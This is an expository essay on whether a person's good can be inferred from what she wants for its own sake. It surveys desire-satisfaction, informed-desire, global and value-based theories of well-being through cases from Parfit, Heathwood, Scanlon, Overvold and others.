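# Can a person's good be inferred from what they want for its own sake, and can those wants change?

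## What do "a person's good" and "terminal preference" mean?

Philosophers use the word "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. One old and popular proposal is that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. But people want many things only as means, such as a bus ticket for the sake of a journey, and want other things for their own sake. Whether a person's good can be inferred from what she wants for its own sake is related to whether reasoning or reflection can revise those wants, because a good that depends on wants might change when they do.

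The idea that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences owes much of its present standing to economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists adopted it because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while they hoped to observe preferences in people's choices.

### Well-being

Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, points out that people constantly talk about well-being in other terms, such as "quality of life", "in one's best interest" and "What's in it for me?" Philosophers also call it "welfare" or "a person's good". In everyday speech "well-being" mostly suggests health, which is plausibly only part of a person's good. The philosophical term also covers lives that go badly, so someone in unending agony has a negative level of well-being.

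A person's good is what is good for that person. A Vermeer painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, without it being clear whether giving it was good for the giver. Some ancient philosophers argued that virtue always benefits the virtuous person. They may be right, but the claim needs an argument, so being moral and being well off are different ideas. Heathwood also distinguishes well-being from what makes the world better. Some people think it is bad when the wicked prosper, and that view assumes that prosperity is good for the wicked.

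"Happiness" also differs in meaning from "well-being". "You look happy today" describes a feeling that may be gone by evening, whereas well-being can concern a whole life. Pleasant feeling may turn out to be all there is to a good life, but that is a theory about well-being, not part of the word's meaning.

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the phrase "good for me" made no sense. When someone calls pleasure good for him, Moore thought, he can mean only that the pleasure is good or that his having it is good, and "for him" adds nothing. The usual reply is that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is the only evaluative word anyone needs. The case of a prosperous scoundrel also seems to count against Moore, since people understand the thought that the scoundrel's good fortune is good for him but not a good thing. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021 and Eden Lin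 answered it in 2025, though most work on well-being proceeds as if Moore had lost. T. M. Scanlon made a milder complaint in 1998. People say they listen to a singer because they enjoy it, and it would be odd to add that enjoyment contributes to their well-being. Perhaps it would be odd because everyone already knows it. The notion of well-being is more useful to someone wondering whether to spend several uncomfortable years on an ambitious project, who may well ask what the project would do for her own well-being.

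### Good in itself and good overall

Winning the lottery might make a person's life better, but only through what the money pays for, such as college or holidays, and the value of those may also lie in their effects. Philosophers of well-being ask what is good for a person in itself, or intrinsically, rather than because of what it brings about.

The difference matters most when something's value in itself differs from its value overall. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants to eat a certain food and does not know that it will set off a severe allergic reaction. Eating it is plainly not in his interest all things considered, since the reaction will cause pain and wreck his other plans. But eating the food he longs for may still be good for him in itself, because all the harm comes from its effects. A nasty medicine is the reverse case, worthless in itself but good overall. Most people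 who defend the claim that getting what you want is good for you mean that it is good in itself, so pointing to terrible consequences does not refute them.

### Kinds of ends

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, distinguishes three kinds of ends using the example of a person who wakes up wanting to go for a two-mile run. If he wants to run just to be out there running, the run is a *final* end. If he wants to run because he wants to be healthy, it is an *instrumental* end. If he wants aerobic exercise, the run is a *constitutive* end, because running is a way of exercising rather than something that leads to exercise. A stationary bicycle would give him exercise equally well, and he might choose between them based on his knees or whether the noise would wake the neighbours.

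By "ends" Schmidtz means things people do pursue, whether or not they ought to. That keeps the vocabulary neutral: to call something a person's final end is to describe her, and leaves open whether the end is any good. (He adds a fourth kind, the "maieutic" end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends; it matters for whether anyone can choose a final end rationally.)

One end can be of several kinds at once. The runner may love running and also want the health. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness. His test for whether we choose something for its own sake is whether we would still choose it if nothing resulted from it. Wealth fails this test because it is "merely useful". He thought happiness was the only thing people always choose for itself and never for anything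 further, and he called it "final without qualification". The modern use of "final end" is looser and includes ends that also serve some other purpose.

Suppose a woman called Ana wants to play the piano well for its own sake. She has no plans to perform and would go on practising if nobody ever heard her. She wants money only for what it buys, including piano lessons. She also wants a glacier on the other side of the world to survive, though she will never see it and expects nothing from it. Playing the piano well is a final end of hers, and money is an instrumental one. If she sets out to play a particular sonata well, that is a constitutive end, because playing the sonata well is part of playing the piano well. Her wish about the glacier doesn't fit easily into these terms, because she does nothing about it.

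The word "terminal" comes from a different literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, contrasts wanting to give one's sister penicillin with wanting to save her life. The penicillin is desirable only because of what one expects it to do. He sets the case out as a small calculation. Give the outcome "sister lives" a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0, and suppose she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

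EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Someone who believed that penicillin causes pneumonia would swap the two probabilities. They would then want to keep the drug away from her instead of giving it to her, even though their utilities were the same. Instrumental wants depend on the probabilities, so a change of factual belief changes them at once. The utilities represent terminal wants, and nothing in the calculation explains how a change of belief could alter them. Much of the dispute about whether people can reason about their ends starts from this picture.

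A person can want something for its own sake and still give it up to prevent something worse. Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin if his sister's recovery somehow led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, but he would still want her to live for her own sake. People also don't reliably know which of their wants are terminal. Someone who wants to ban guns may take a moment to see that she wants the ban in order to reduce crime, and that she wants less crime for the sake of people's lives. Ana could likewise be wrong about the piano, and may really want her late father's approval.

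### Preference, desire, goal, end

Writers on this subject often use these words interchangeably, and often harmlessly, but their meanings differ. A preference is comparative, in that a person prefers X to Y. A desire has a single object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, so Ana can simply desire to play well. A desire for X can easily be treated as a preference for X happening over X not happening. A goal or an end is more than a desire or a preference, because it is something a person pursues. In Schmidtz's example, his car is valuable to him all the time, but it becomes something to pursue only when the parking brake fails and it starts to roll down the hill. Ana's wish about the glacier is likewise a desire and a preference but not a goal, at least until she takes some step towards fulfilling it.

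A preference, as ordinarily understood, is a state of mind, and a choice is an action that may or may not express it. Some economists define preferences by the choices people make, but a person can prefer one lottery prize to another even if she will never get to choose between them.

This report uses *terminal preference* to mean a preference for something for its own sake. "Intrinsic desire", "final end" and "terminal goal" appear where particular authors use them. Philosophers also use "satisfied" in a technical sense. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, gives the standard definition, on which a preference for some state of affairs counts as satisfied if that state of affairs occurs. The person need not feel satisfied. If the glacier survives, Ana's preference is satisfied even if she never hears of it.

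### The inference and its two readings

With the terms in place, the inference at issue is short:

> S wants X for its own sake.
>
> So X is good for S.

"Good" here means good in itself, and "for its own sake" excludes Ana's desire for money, since she wants money only as a means. Heathwood observes that it is natural to suppose that getting something wanted only as a means has instrumental value at best. Inferring that something is good for Ana because she wants it for its own sake does not rule out that things she has never wanted are good for her too. A theory that rules this out needs a further premise.

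On the *constitutive* reading, wanting X for its own sake makes X good for S. Playing the piano well is good for Ana because she wants it, and if she had wanted to carve spoons instead, carving spoons would have been good for her. She could be wrong about what she wants or how to get it, but if she does want to play well for its own sake, she can't be wrong that it is good for her.

On the *evidential* reading, S's wanting X only indicates that X is good for S, as a rash may indicate measles. Something else makes X good, and Ana's wanting it is a sign that she has noticed. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson defend a version of this view for economics, on which people's preferences reliably indicate their good if they aim to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. One attraction of this claim is that people can accept it without committing to a theory of well-being.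 Hersch (2015) describes why that would appeal to policy-makers, who may prefer not to take sides among philosophers but still need to connect what people prefer with how well they fare.

Preferences can be bad evidence of a person's good. Both of Hausman and McPherson's conditions can fail, and Ana's desire for the glacier to survive may fail the first, since she does not want this for her own benefit. Sarch (2015) objects that more work is needed to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. The objection is fair, because checking how well preferences indicate a person's good requires some other way of identifying that good. The policy-maker would then need the theories of well-being they hoped to avoid.

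Heathwood, in the manner of Socrates, asks the question underlying the two readings: do we want these things because it is good to have them, or is it good to have them because we want them? Aristotle gave the first answer, writing in the *Metaphysics* that desire follows opinion, not the reverse. The constitutive reading requires the second answer.

### Real and apparent goods

The worry that a person might want the wrong thing is much older than welfare economics. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that many people seem healthy when a doctor can see that they are not, and that the same is true of the soul. He applies this to tyrants, whom Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, envies because they can kill or exile anyone they please. Socrates replies that tyrants do what seems best to them but nothing that they want. People who drink foul medicine want health, not the drinking, and people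 who risk a sea voyage want wealth. Whoever does one thing for the sake of another wants the other thing. The tyrant wants his own good, and he exiles his rival because he thinks this will serve it. If it does not, he has not done what he wanted.

Polus calls this monstrous, and he has a point. Socrates uses "want" only for what is really good, so nobody can want what is bad for him. That makes it safe to infer a person's good from what she wants, but the inference is useless because she can no longer find out what she wants by consulting her own mind. Modern theories use the word as Polus does. In their sense, the tyrant wanted his rival gone and got what he wanted, whether or not it did him any good. His mistake is about a means, and someone who thinks that terminal preferences settle a person's good can say so as readily as Socrates.

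Aristotle raises the problem about ends. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that wish is for the end and asks whether its object is the good or what seems good. If it is the good, then people who choose badly did not wish for what they chose, which is Socrates' paradox again. If it is what seems good, then nothing is by nature an object of wish, and each person wishes for whatever appeals to him. Aristotle answers that the good is the object of wish without qualification, but the object for each particular person is what seems good to him. The two coincide in a person of good character, much as a healthy body finds wholesome what really is wholesome. Other people mistake what is good mostly because of pleasure.

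A person's *real good*, in this old sense, is what is in fact good for her, rather than what only seems good for her. The phrase is neutral about what makes something good for her, so people can use it whether they think that depends entirely on what she wants or not at all.

### The rival theories

According to the *actual-desire theory*, a person's good consists in getting what she actually wants for its own sake. According to the *informed-desire theory*, her good depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and appreciated them vividly. On an *objective-list theory*, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On a *hybrid theory*, a person benefits when she gets something worthwhile and also wants or enjoys it. *Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is good for people in itself and only pain is bad for them in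 itself.

On the constitutive reading, only an actual-desire theorist accepts the inference unchanged. An informed-desire theorist accepts it if "wants" is replaced with "would want if informed". A hybrid theorist thinks playing the piano is good for Ana partly because she loves it and partly because playing it well is worth doing. An objective-list theorist denies that her wanting to play helps make it good for her, but can still treat the wanting as evidence that it is, and may think it rather good evidence in this case.

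## Does getting what you want for its own sake make your life go better?

On the actual-desire theory it does, and nothing else makes a life go better in itself.

Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, states the simplest version of the desire-satisfaction theory. On this version, it is good in itself for a person to get something she wants for its own sake, and bad in itself for her not to get it. The amount of good or bad equals the strength of the desire. The value of a life, or of any period of it, is the sum of these amounts.

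The person must also still want the thing when she gets it. If Ana wants fame today and it arrives tomorrow, when she no longer cares, it does her no good on this theory. Henry Sidgwick complained that often the things people want most turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". This condition answers his complaint, since someone disappointed in that way has usually stopped wanting the thing.

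Counting only terminal preferences also excludes some wants whose satisfaction does a person no good. Suppose a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. Her wish has come true, but she is no better off. Heathwood has since come to doubt the restriction, because a father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants the marks only as a means. But the father probably also wants his son to do well for its own sake, and the marks may show that his son is doing well.

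### From Hobbes to welfare economics

Ancient and medieval philosophers mostly raised the view to reject it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles defends it, saying that a man should let his desires grow as large as possible and then satisfy them all. Thomas Hobbes was more sympathetic. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that whatever a man desires "is it which he for his part calleth good". This describes how people use the word, but Sidgwick read it as a claim about a person's good, and his *Methods of Ethics* (1907) contains what may be the first thorough discussion of the theory. Sidgwick thought the theory was stronger when based on the desires a person would have if she could foresee what getting each thing would be like. This was an early form of the informed-desire theory, though in the end he did not accept it either.

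Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* recounts how the theory took hold in the twentieth century, most deeply among economists. In 1920 A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He wanted to measure it in money, but saw that he could do so only indirectly, through what people desire and how much they would pay for it. He therefore treated desire as evidence of welfare, the evidential reading from the previous section. Later economists stopped referring to states of consciousness and moved to the constitutive reading. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

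Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, thinks this move confuses a person's preferences with her well-being. In the formal theory of rational choice, her preferences represent her conclusions about what to choose, all things considered, and she may have reached those conclusions partly for other people's sake. Her preference ranking can therefore be a good basis for predicting what she will do, or for making social decisions that respect her wishes, even if it doesn't measure how well her life is going. So the success of preference-based economics lends the actual-desire theory little support. The theory needs independent arguments, and some still think it has them, including Mariqueo-Russell (2023) in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*.

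### Three arguments for the theory

The best-known argument starts from *internalism about well-being*. Peter Railton gave its standard formulation in 1986: what is good in itself for a person must have some link to the things that would strike him as "compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware". Anything else, he thought, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The argument can be set out like this:

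1. Nothing is good in itself for a person unless it would attract her, at least if she were rational and aware.
2. To be attracted to something in this way is to desire it.
3. So nothing is good in itself for a person unless she desires it, or would desire it if she were rational and aware.

The first premise is hard to deny. If Ana is bored by opera and would stay bored however much she learned about it, it's odd to say that sitting through *Tosca* improves her life in itself. But the conclusion is much weaker than the actual-desire theory. Railton's "at least if" allows for desires that Ana doesn't have and would acquire only with better information. The conclusion also makes desire only necessary for a benefit, while the theory makes it sufficient too. A hybrid theorist, who thinks Ana benefits only from worthwhile things that she also wants, can accept the whole argument. Internalism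 is therefore a stronger objection to the plain objective-list theory than it is an argument for the actual-desire theory, and Heathwood claims only that it gives "indirect support".

A second argument goes by way of reasons for action:

1. A person has reason to do only what would satisfy her desires.
2. She always has some reason to do what is in her own interest.
3. So what is in her interest must be what would satisfy her desires.

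Strictly, the premises show only that acting in her own interest always satisfies some desire of hers, not that her interest consists in that satisfaction, though the desire theory would explain the connection neatly. The first premise is a larger difficulty. Scanlon denies that desires are usually what give people reasons. Suppose Scanlon would badly want to learn French if he fully appreciated what speaking it well would do for his life. His reason to learn it would be the enjoyment and the other benefits, and the desire would be a response to them. Warren Quinn made a similar point by imagining a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news. Quinn could not see how being in this state gives the man any reason to turn on radios.

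The third argument is the most ambitious. Most people agree that getting what you want is at least one good thing. Heathwood proposes to test the bolder hypothesis that it is the only one, by checking whether it can account for the other things people regard as good:

1. When pleasure, friendship or knowledge seems good for someone, she nearly always wants it.
2. When someone truly doesn't want one of these things, it is doubtful that it benefits her.
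3. So the best explanation of why these things are good for people is that people want them.

Perhaps a pleasant experience is just one that the person having it wants to be having, in which case the desire theory already covers pleasure. If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling that someone could have without caring about it, it isn't clear why the feeling would be good for a person who was indifferent to it. Almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they look like universal goods. The desire theory also handles Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like, better than hedonism does. The machine would give someone who wants to write a great novel only the experience of writing one, so her desire would go unsatisfied.

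The first premise of this argument gives it little support by itself, because people would also want pleasure, friendship and knowledge if these things were good regardless of desire and people recognized this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being argues similarly that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, not because doing it would satisfy a desire. The two explanations have different implications only for unusual people, such as a man with no interest in having friends. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit this man as that it would. That's fair, but it is weak support for a theory of everyone's good.

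### Adding up a life

The three clauses of the theory amount to a formula. Number a person's terminal desires 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *s* be the strength of a desire, and let *f* be +1 if she gets the thing and −1 if she doesn't. Then

W = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

where W is how well that stretch of life goes for her. Suppose that on an ordinary day Ana wants to play her sonata well (strength 8) and wants to spend the evening with a friend (strength 5), and gets both. She also wants some quiet (strength 3), and the neighbours are drilling. Her day comes to 8 + 5 − 3 = 10. Another forty years of such days, about 14,600 of them, come to 146,000.

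Theories that add things up in this way are *summative*. In 1984 Derek Parfit challenged them with an imaginary offer. He will inject you with an addictive drug, and from then on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within the hour. You always will, because Parfit will supply as much of the drug as you need. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

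If Ana accepts Parfit's offer, she has a new desire of strength 9 each morning and satisfies it. Suppose she also wishes, with strength 4, that she were not addicted. Her daily total then rises from 10 to 10 + 9 − 4 = 15, and her total over forty years comes to 219,000. According to the formula, accepting makes her life 50 percent better.

Parfit was surely right that few people would accept his offer. The formula goes wrong because it implies that Ana's life goes better when she satisfies a desire that someone created only so that she could satisfy it. As Scanlon observes, if satisfying more desires always made a life better, everyone would be well advised to take up as many easily satisfied desires as possible, which is absurd.

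One fix is to count only the desires a person wants to have. Ana doesn't want her craving, so it wouldn't count. But then nothing would be good for animals, or for people who never form a view about their own desires.

Parfit suggested counting only *global* preferences, which are preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, what Ana wants each morning doesn't count. The better life for her is the one she would rather lead, and she would rather lead the life without the drug. The verdicts differ because a person can prefer a life in which her desires are satisfied less.

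But a global theory goes wrong in a case that the summative theory gets right. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) adapts the familiar case of a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. Ana can divert it onto a side track, but she is standing on that track herself. She reflects that each of the five matters as much as she does, and reluctantly pulls the lever. Of the two lives open to her, she preferred the one that ends there, so a global theory implies that pulling the lever was best for her. It plainly wasn't, since she gave up her life for other people. The summative theory implies that it was worse for her, because by dying she lost forty years of satisfied desires, or 146,000 on the figures above.

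A global theorist could count only those of Ana's preferences about her life that she forms with her own interests in mind. But then he needs an account of her interests before he can apply the theory. Another worry is that many people seldom think about their lives as a whole, and some can't. It also isn't obvious why a preference about a whole life should always outrank the desires a person has while living it. Still, the global theory may have more followers than it seems. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that it is indistinguishable from the view, popular among social scientists, that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life.

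### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood keeps the sum but changes what counts toward it. He starts from a story by the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has been working indoors all morning longs to go for a walk. As he gets up, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, asking him to come round. He goes, with a sinking heart, and spends the afternoon trying to cheer the acquaintance up. In one sense he must have wanted to go, since nobody made him, but in another sense he didn't want to at all.

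Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses. In the *behavioural* sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to try to get it. She therefore wants to do anything she does voluntarily, and what she wants most is whatever she would choose. In the *attraction* sense, she wants something if she finds it appealing and views it with some enthusiasm. She can do something she has no desire to do in this sense, and her desire is stronger the more the thing appeals to her. Heathwood argues that only desires in the attraction sense bear on well-being. Railton's internalism fits the attraction sense best, since he wrote of what a person would find "compelling or attractive".

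Whether this solves the drug case depends on how Ana feels about her morning injection. Suppose it holds no appeal for her, and she just finds herself reaching for the needle, much as Quinn's man reaches for radios. Then the 9 becomes 0. If her wish to be free of the drug is heartfelt, her day comes to 10 + 0 − 4 = 6, which gives the right answer, that she was better off before. Heathwood thinks Parfit's description suggests an addict of this kind.

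But if the drug does appeal to her every morning, her day comes to 15 again, and Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits her, even if she wishes she didn't have it. He points out that, unlike a real addiction, it doesn't make her ill, cost her anything or get in the way of her work and friendships, and she never has to worry about her supply. It's more like discovering a new food or hobby that she comes to love.

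This is persuasive if Ana enjoys the drug, but Parfit stipulated that the injections are not pleasant. Heathwood can reply that his second kind of addict doesn't fit that description, because he thinks being attracted to something you believe you have amounts to taking pleasure in it. Someone who rejects this view of pleasure can describe a worse case, in which Ana longs for the injection each morning, gets no enjoyment from it, and would much rather be rid of the longing. It's much harder to believe that this addiction is good for her. So counting only attraction solves the problem when the addict acts from compulsion, but when she is attracted to the drug, a defender of the view has to either adopt Heathwood's theory of pleasure or accept the unwelcome result that the addiction is good for her.

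The distinction also helps explain self-sacrifice and resisted cravings. Suppose you let a friend have the last slice of pizza, though you are craving it, and never regret it. You did what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, yet you gave something up. The attraction version can explain this, because the slice appealed to you far more than the thought of your friend eating it did. Similarly, someone who spends a month craving cigarettes and resisting them gets what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, at every moment. He would still call it a terrible month, and the attraction version implies that he is right.

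One objection is that the restriction leaves out too much. If a being that pursues goals but finds nothing appealing set out to win a game of chess and won, something would seem to have gone well for it. Heathwood thinks that people who agree are picturing someone like Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that really didn't care whether it won would win the way the chess computer Deep Blue did, and he doesn't find it intuitive that winning would do such a being any good.

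The restriction also makes a person's good harder to measure. Economists were first drawn to preferences because choices reveal what people want in the behavioural sense, but choices are a much poorer guide to what people find appealing. Heathwood replies that ease of measurement is no sign that a theory is true.

### Wanting things that do you harm

Philosophers often take the allergy case from the previous section to refute the actual-desire theory. The man wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, so restricting the theory to terminal preferences doesn't exclude his desire. Many philosophers respond by moving to the informed-desire theory, arguing that he wouldn't want the pie if he knew about the allergy.

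Heathwood thinks the move unnecessary, because the sum already gives the right answer. Suppose the man wants the pie with strength 6. Eating it gives him +6, but he then spends the evening failing to get many other things he wants, such as not to feel sick and to go for a walk, which might total −40. Eating the pie is therefore very bad for him overall. The sum still counts eating it as good for him in itself, and Heathwood tests this claim by comparing two stretches of the man's life that both end a few minutes after the decision, before any symptoms start. The stretch in which he has eaten the pie he longed for seems better for him than the one in which he sits looking at it. This reply doesn't depend on a guess about what the man would want if he knew more, which is an advantage because he might know all about the allergy and still crave the pie.

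The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an adolescent who is so angry at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. The crudest desire theory counts only what a person wants at the moment, so it implies that pulling the trigger is the best thing he can do for himself. A summative theory avoids this conclusion because it also counts the later desires he would have satisfied if he had lived.

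The other half of Heathwood's reply, that getting what he wants would still be good for the boy in itself, is harder to accept here. But on the simplest version of the theory, he would get no benefit at all. He wants to shoot himself only as a means of hurting his mother, and the theory counts a desire only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled. Her grief would begin after his death, when he no longer wanted anything. The reply is harder to accept if he wants the act of defiance for its own sake, because the theory then implies a momentary benefit, though a tiny one compared with the loss.

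Heathwood concludes that harmful desires are not a problem for the theory. In 2005 he still thought the simplest version was probably false, but his reason was that people also desire things remote from their own lives, as in Parfit's example of wanting a dying stranger to recover.

### Wanting to be badly off

Some people want their own lives to go badly. Richard Kraut describes a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he punishes himself by taking an arduous and boring job. On the desire theory, he can get what he wants and still be badly off. Being bored means wanting to be doing something else, so his days are full of frustrated desires. Suppose these count for −40 in his welfare, and satisfying his desire to be badly off, which has a strength of 10, adds 10. His total is then −30, so he is still badly off, but slightly less so because he got what he wanted.

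Now suppose the job is not so bad, and the frustrations add up to only −6. If he is badly off, his desire to be badly off is satisfied, which adds 10 and brings him to +4, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, that desire is frustrated, which subtracts 10 and brings him to −16, so he is badly off. The theory therefore implies that he is badly off if and only if he isn't.

Let B be the balance of all his other desires, and let *s* be the strength of his desire that his total be negative. He can be badly off without contradiction only if B + s is below zero, and he can avoid being badly off without contradiction only if B − s is zero or more. Neither is possible when B is at least −s but less than s. If someone's only desire is to be badly off, B is 0 and any strength of desire produces the paradox. The paradox also arises for someone whose life is otherwise going fairly well, with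 a balance of +5, if her desire to be badly off has a strength of 10.

Heathwood suggests that perhaps nobody could have exactly one desire, but this helps only with the case of a person who has a single desire. His main reply is that a similar paradox arises without any theory of well-being. Imagine a man whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. That desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't. Everyone has to deal with this paradox, and Heathwood expects its solution to solve the one about well-being too.

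Ben Bradley objected in 2009 that wanting your desires to be frustrated is paradoxical on its face, whereas wanting your life to go badly looks like an ordinary, if sad, state of mind and is paradoxical only if the desire theory is true. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, answers that the nature of well-being may be hidden from people who use the word correctly, in which case paradoxes about it may be hidden too. This shows that the theory could survive the paradox, but it doesn't make the result any more natural. Most people would say that the self-hating woman with a balance of +5 is doing reasonably well and isn't getting her wish, but both can't be true under the simple theory.

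### Goals and values instead of desires

Some philosophers agree that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, but replace desires with something more demanding. Simon Keller and Scanlon both use goals. Keller holds that achieving a goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is foolish or immoral. Like actual-desire theorists, he doesn't judge what people pursue, but he excludes what they merely wish for. Ana's wish about the glacier therefore doesn't matter to her well-being unless she does something about it.

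Scanlon adds the condition that the aims be *rational*. On his view, a life goes better in part through success in the aims a person actually has, provided there is no good reason to revise or abandon them. He uses "aim" broadly enough to include ongoing ones, such as being a good son. His account explains why it matters that a person has adopted an aim, since nobody can pursue everything worthwhile and part of living is choosing what to pursue. It also explains why an astronomer who has spent her career on a theory about a distant star gains if the star has the chemical composition she hoped for, while most people with the same hope would gain nothing. And it answers Parfit's offer, because the prospect of easily satisfying an aim is not, in general, a good reason to adopt it. But the account requires someone to judge which aims are rational by a standard other than what the person wants.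 Scanlon readily accepts this, but an actual-desire theorist can't.

Raibley sets out a theory based on values, close to one Valerie Tiberius developed with several co-authors. On this theory, a person values something if she stably likes or loves it for its own sake, identifies with that attitude, lets it guide her feelings and decisions, and treats it as justifying what she does. She must also know well enough what the thing is like. Her life goes better when she knowingly realizes one of her values through her own activity, in proportion to how much it matters to her, and worse when she fails. Raibley adds up these gains and losses much as Heathwood does, but with values in place of desires.

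Counting only the wants a person identifies with has the advantage of excluding urges and compulsions. Ana's craving for the drug doesn't count because she doesn't identify with it, and neither does a passing urge to knock down icicles. It is also harder for a person to inflate her well-being by picking up easily satisfied desires, because she can't easily change what she cares about most.

These theories leave out some things that seem to benefit people. A devoted fan whose team wins the cup has achieved nothing herself, but Heathwood thinks it implausible to deny that the win is good for her. In Raibley's example, someone walking through a market sees a crate of fine apples, suddenly wants one, buys it and eats it. None of her values is involved, but the apple surely does her a little good.

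People can also identify with the wrong things. Nomy Arpaly imagines a woman with severe anorexia, weighing less than eighty-five pounds, who sees some cake in the fridge, decides that it isn't worth the calories, and walks away feeling dignified and in control. Her refusal, unlike her hunger, expresses her values, so a theory based only on values would imply that refusing the cake is better for her. Raibley responds that realizing one's values is only one of the things that make a life go well, alongside goods such as health and happiness. On this view, knowing everything a person values isn't enough to tell how well her life is going.

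## What if the thing you want lies outside your own life?

People want many things for their own sake that don't seem to benefit them. In the standard example, from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. He gets something he wanted for its own sake, but it is hard to believe that this makes his life any better.

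Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, sets out the objection in two premises:

1. If the satisfaction of any desire benefits the person who has it, then Parfit benefits when his desire about the stranger comes true.
2. Parfit does not benefit.
3. So the satisfaction of a desire does not always benefit the person who has it.

If the second premise is true, we can't infer that something is good for Parfit just because he wants it for its own sake. Counting only terminal preferences doesn't help, because this preference is terminal. Nor does counting only informed ones, since, as James Griffin pointed out, a wish for a stranger's success can be well informed, and so was Leonardo da Vinci's wish that human beings might fly, which the Wright brothers fulfilled centuries later.

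Heathwood's 2005 theory avoids Parfit's example by requiring that a person still have the desire when it comes true. But Lukas also mentions a wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime. If it is prime, someone with this wish has what he wants while he wants it, yet he seems no better off.

### Wishes that come true after death

Some wishes are harder to dismiss than Leonardo's. People want their children to flourish after their own deaths, and survivors try to carry out what the dead wanted done with their remains. Heathwood says it isn't obvious that survivors do this to benefit the dead, since they may simply be showing respect.

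If a person's wish comes true only after they have died, it is unclear when they could benefit from it. Dale Dorsey answers that they benefited when they had the desire. On this view, the Wright brothers made Leonardo's life in Renaissance Italy go slightly better by achieving the human flight he had wanted.

Joel Feinberg described a woman called Judy who spends thirty years building up an institution, both for the good she thinks it does and for her own glory. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced. Her friends hide this from her, and she dies content. Many people think her life went worse because of the collapse. If they are right, it's hard to see why it should matter much whether the collapse came a month before her death or a month after, since either way her life's work is in ruins and she knows nothing about it. So posthumous benefit and harm can look quite natural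 in examples like Judy's, even though they look absurd in examples like Parfit's.

### Can anyone sacrifice their own good?

Robert Adams raised a different difficulty. *Altruistic* desires can lead a person to give up her own good for someone else's. *Idealistic* desires can lead her to give it up for nobody's benefit, as when love of truthfulness makes her tell the truth even when doing so harms her greatly. She may do this knowingly and prefer it on the whole. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, gives a more everyday example: someone might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her career, without supposing that saving the forest would be better for her.

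Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that some desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. His target was the view that the best act for a person is the one she would most want to do if fully informed. The argument runs as follows:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost, and could have done something better for herself.
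2. If she does it voluntarily, it is what she most wants to do.
3. If she also knows all the relevant facts, it is what she most wants to do when informed.
4. According to the theory, whatever she most wants to do when informed is best for her.
5. So if she acts voluntarily and with full knowledge, she cannot be sacrificing anything.

Overvold imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a huge life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish college and have happy lives. The theory implies that the father did what was best for himself, which is absurd.

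The second premise uses "want" in the behavioural sense, so even someone who acts from a sense of duty counts as doing what she wants. A philosopher who thinks that a belief about duty can move people without any desire could reject that premise. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, prefers not to rely on this objection and replies instead that the fourth premise is true of only one kind of desire theory. On a summative theory, as in the trolley case, we compare the satisfied and frustrated desires within each life, regardless of which life the father prefers.

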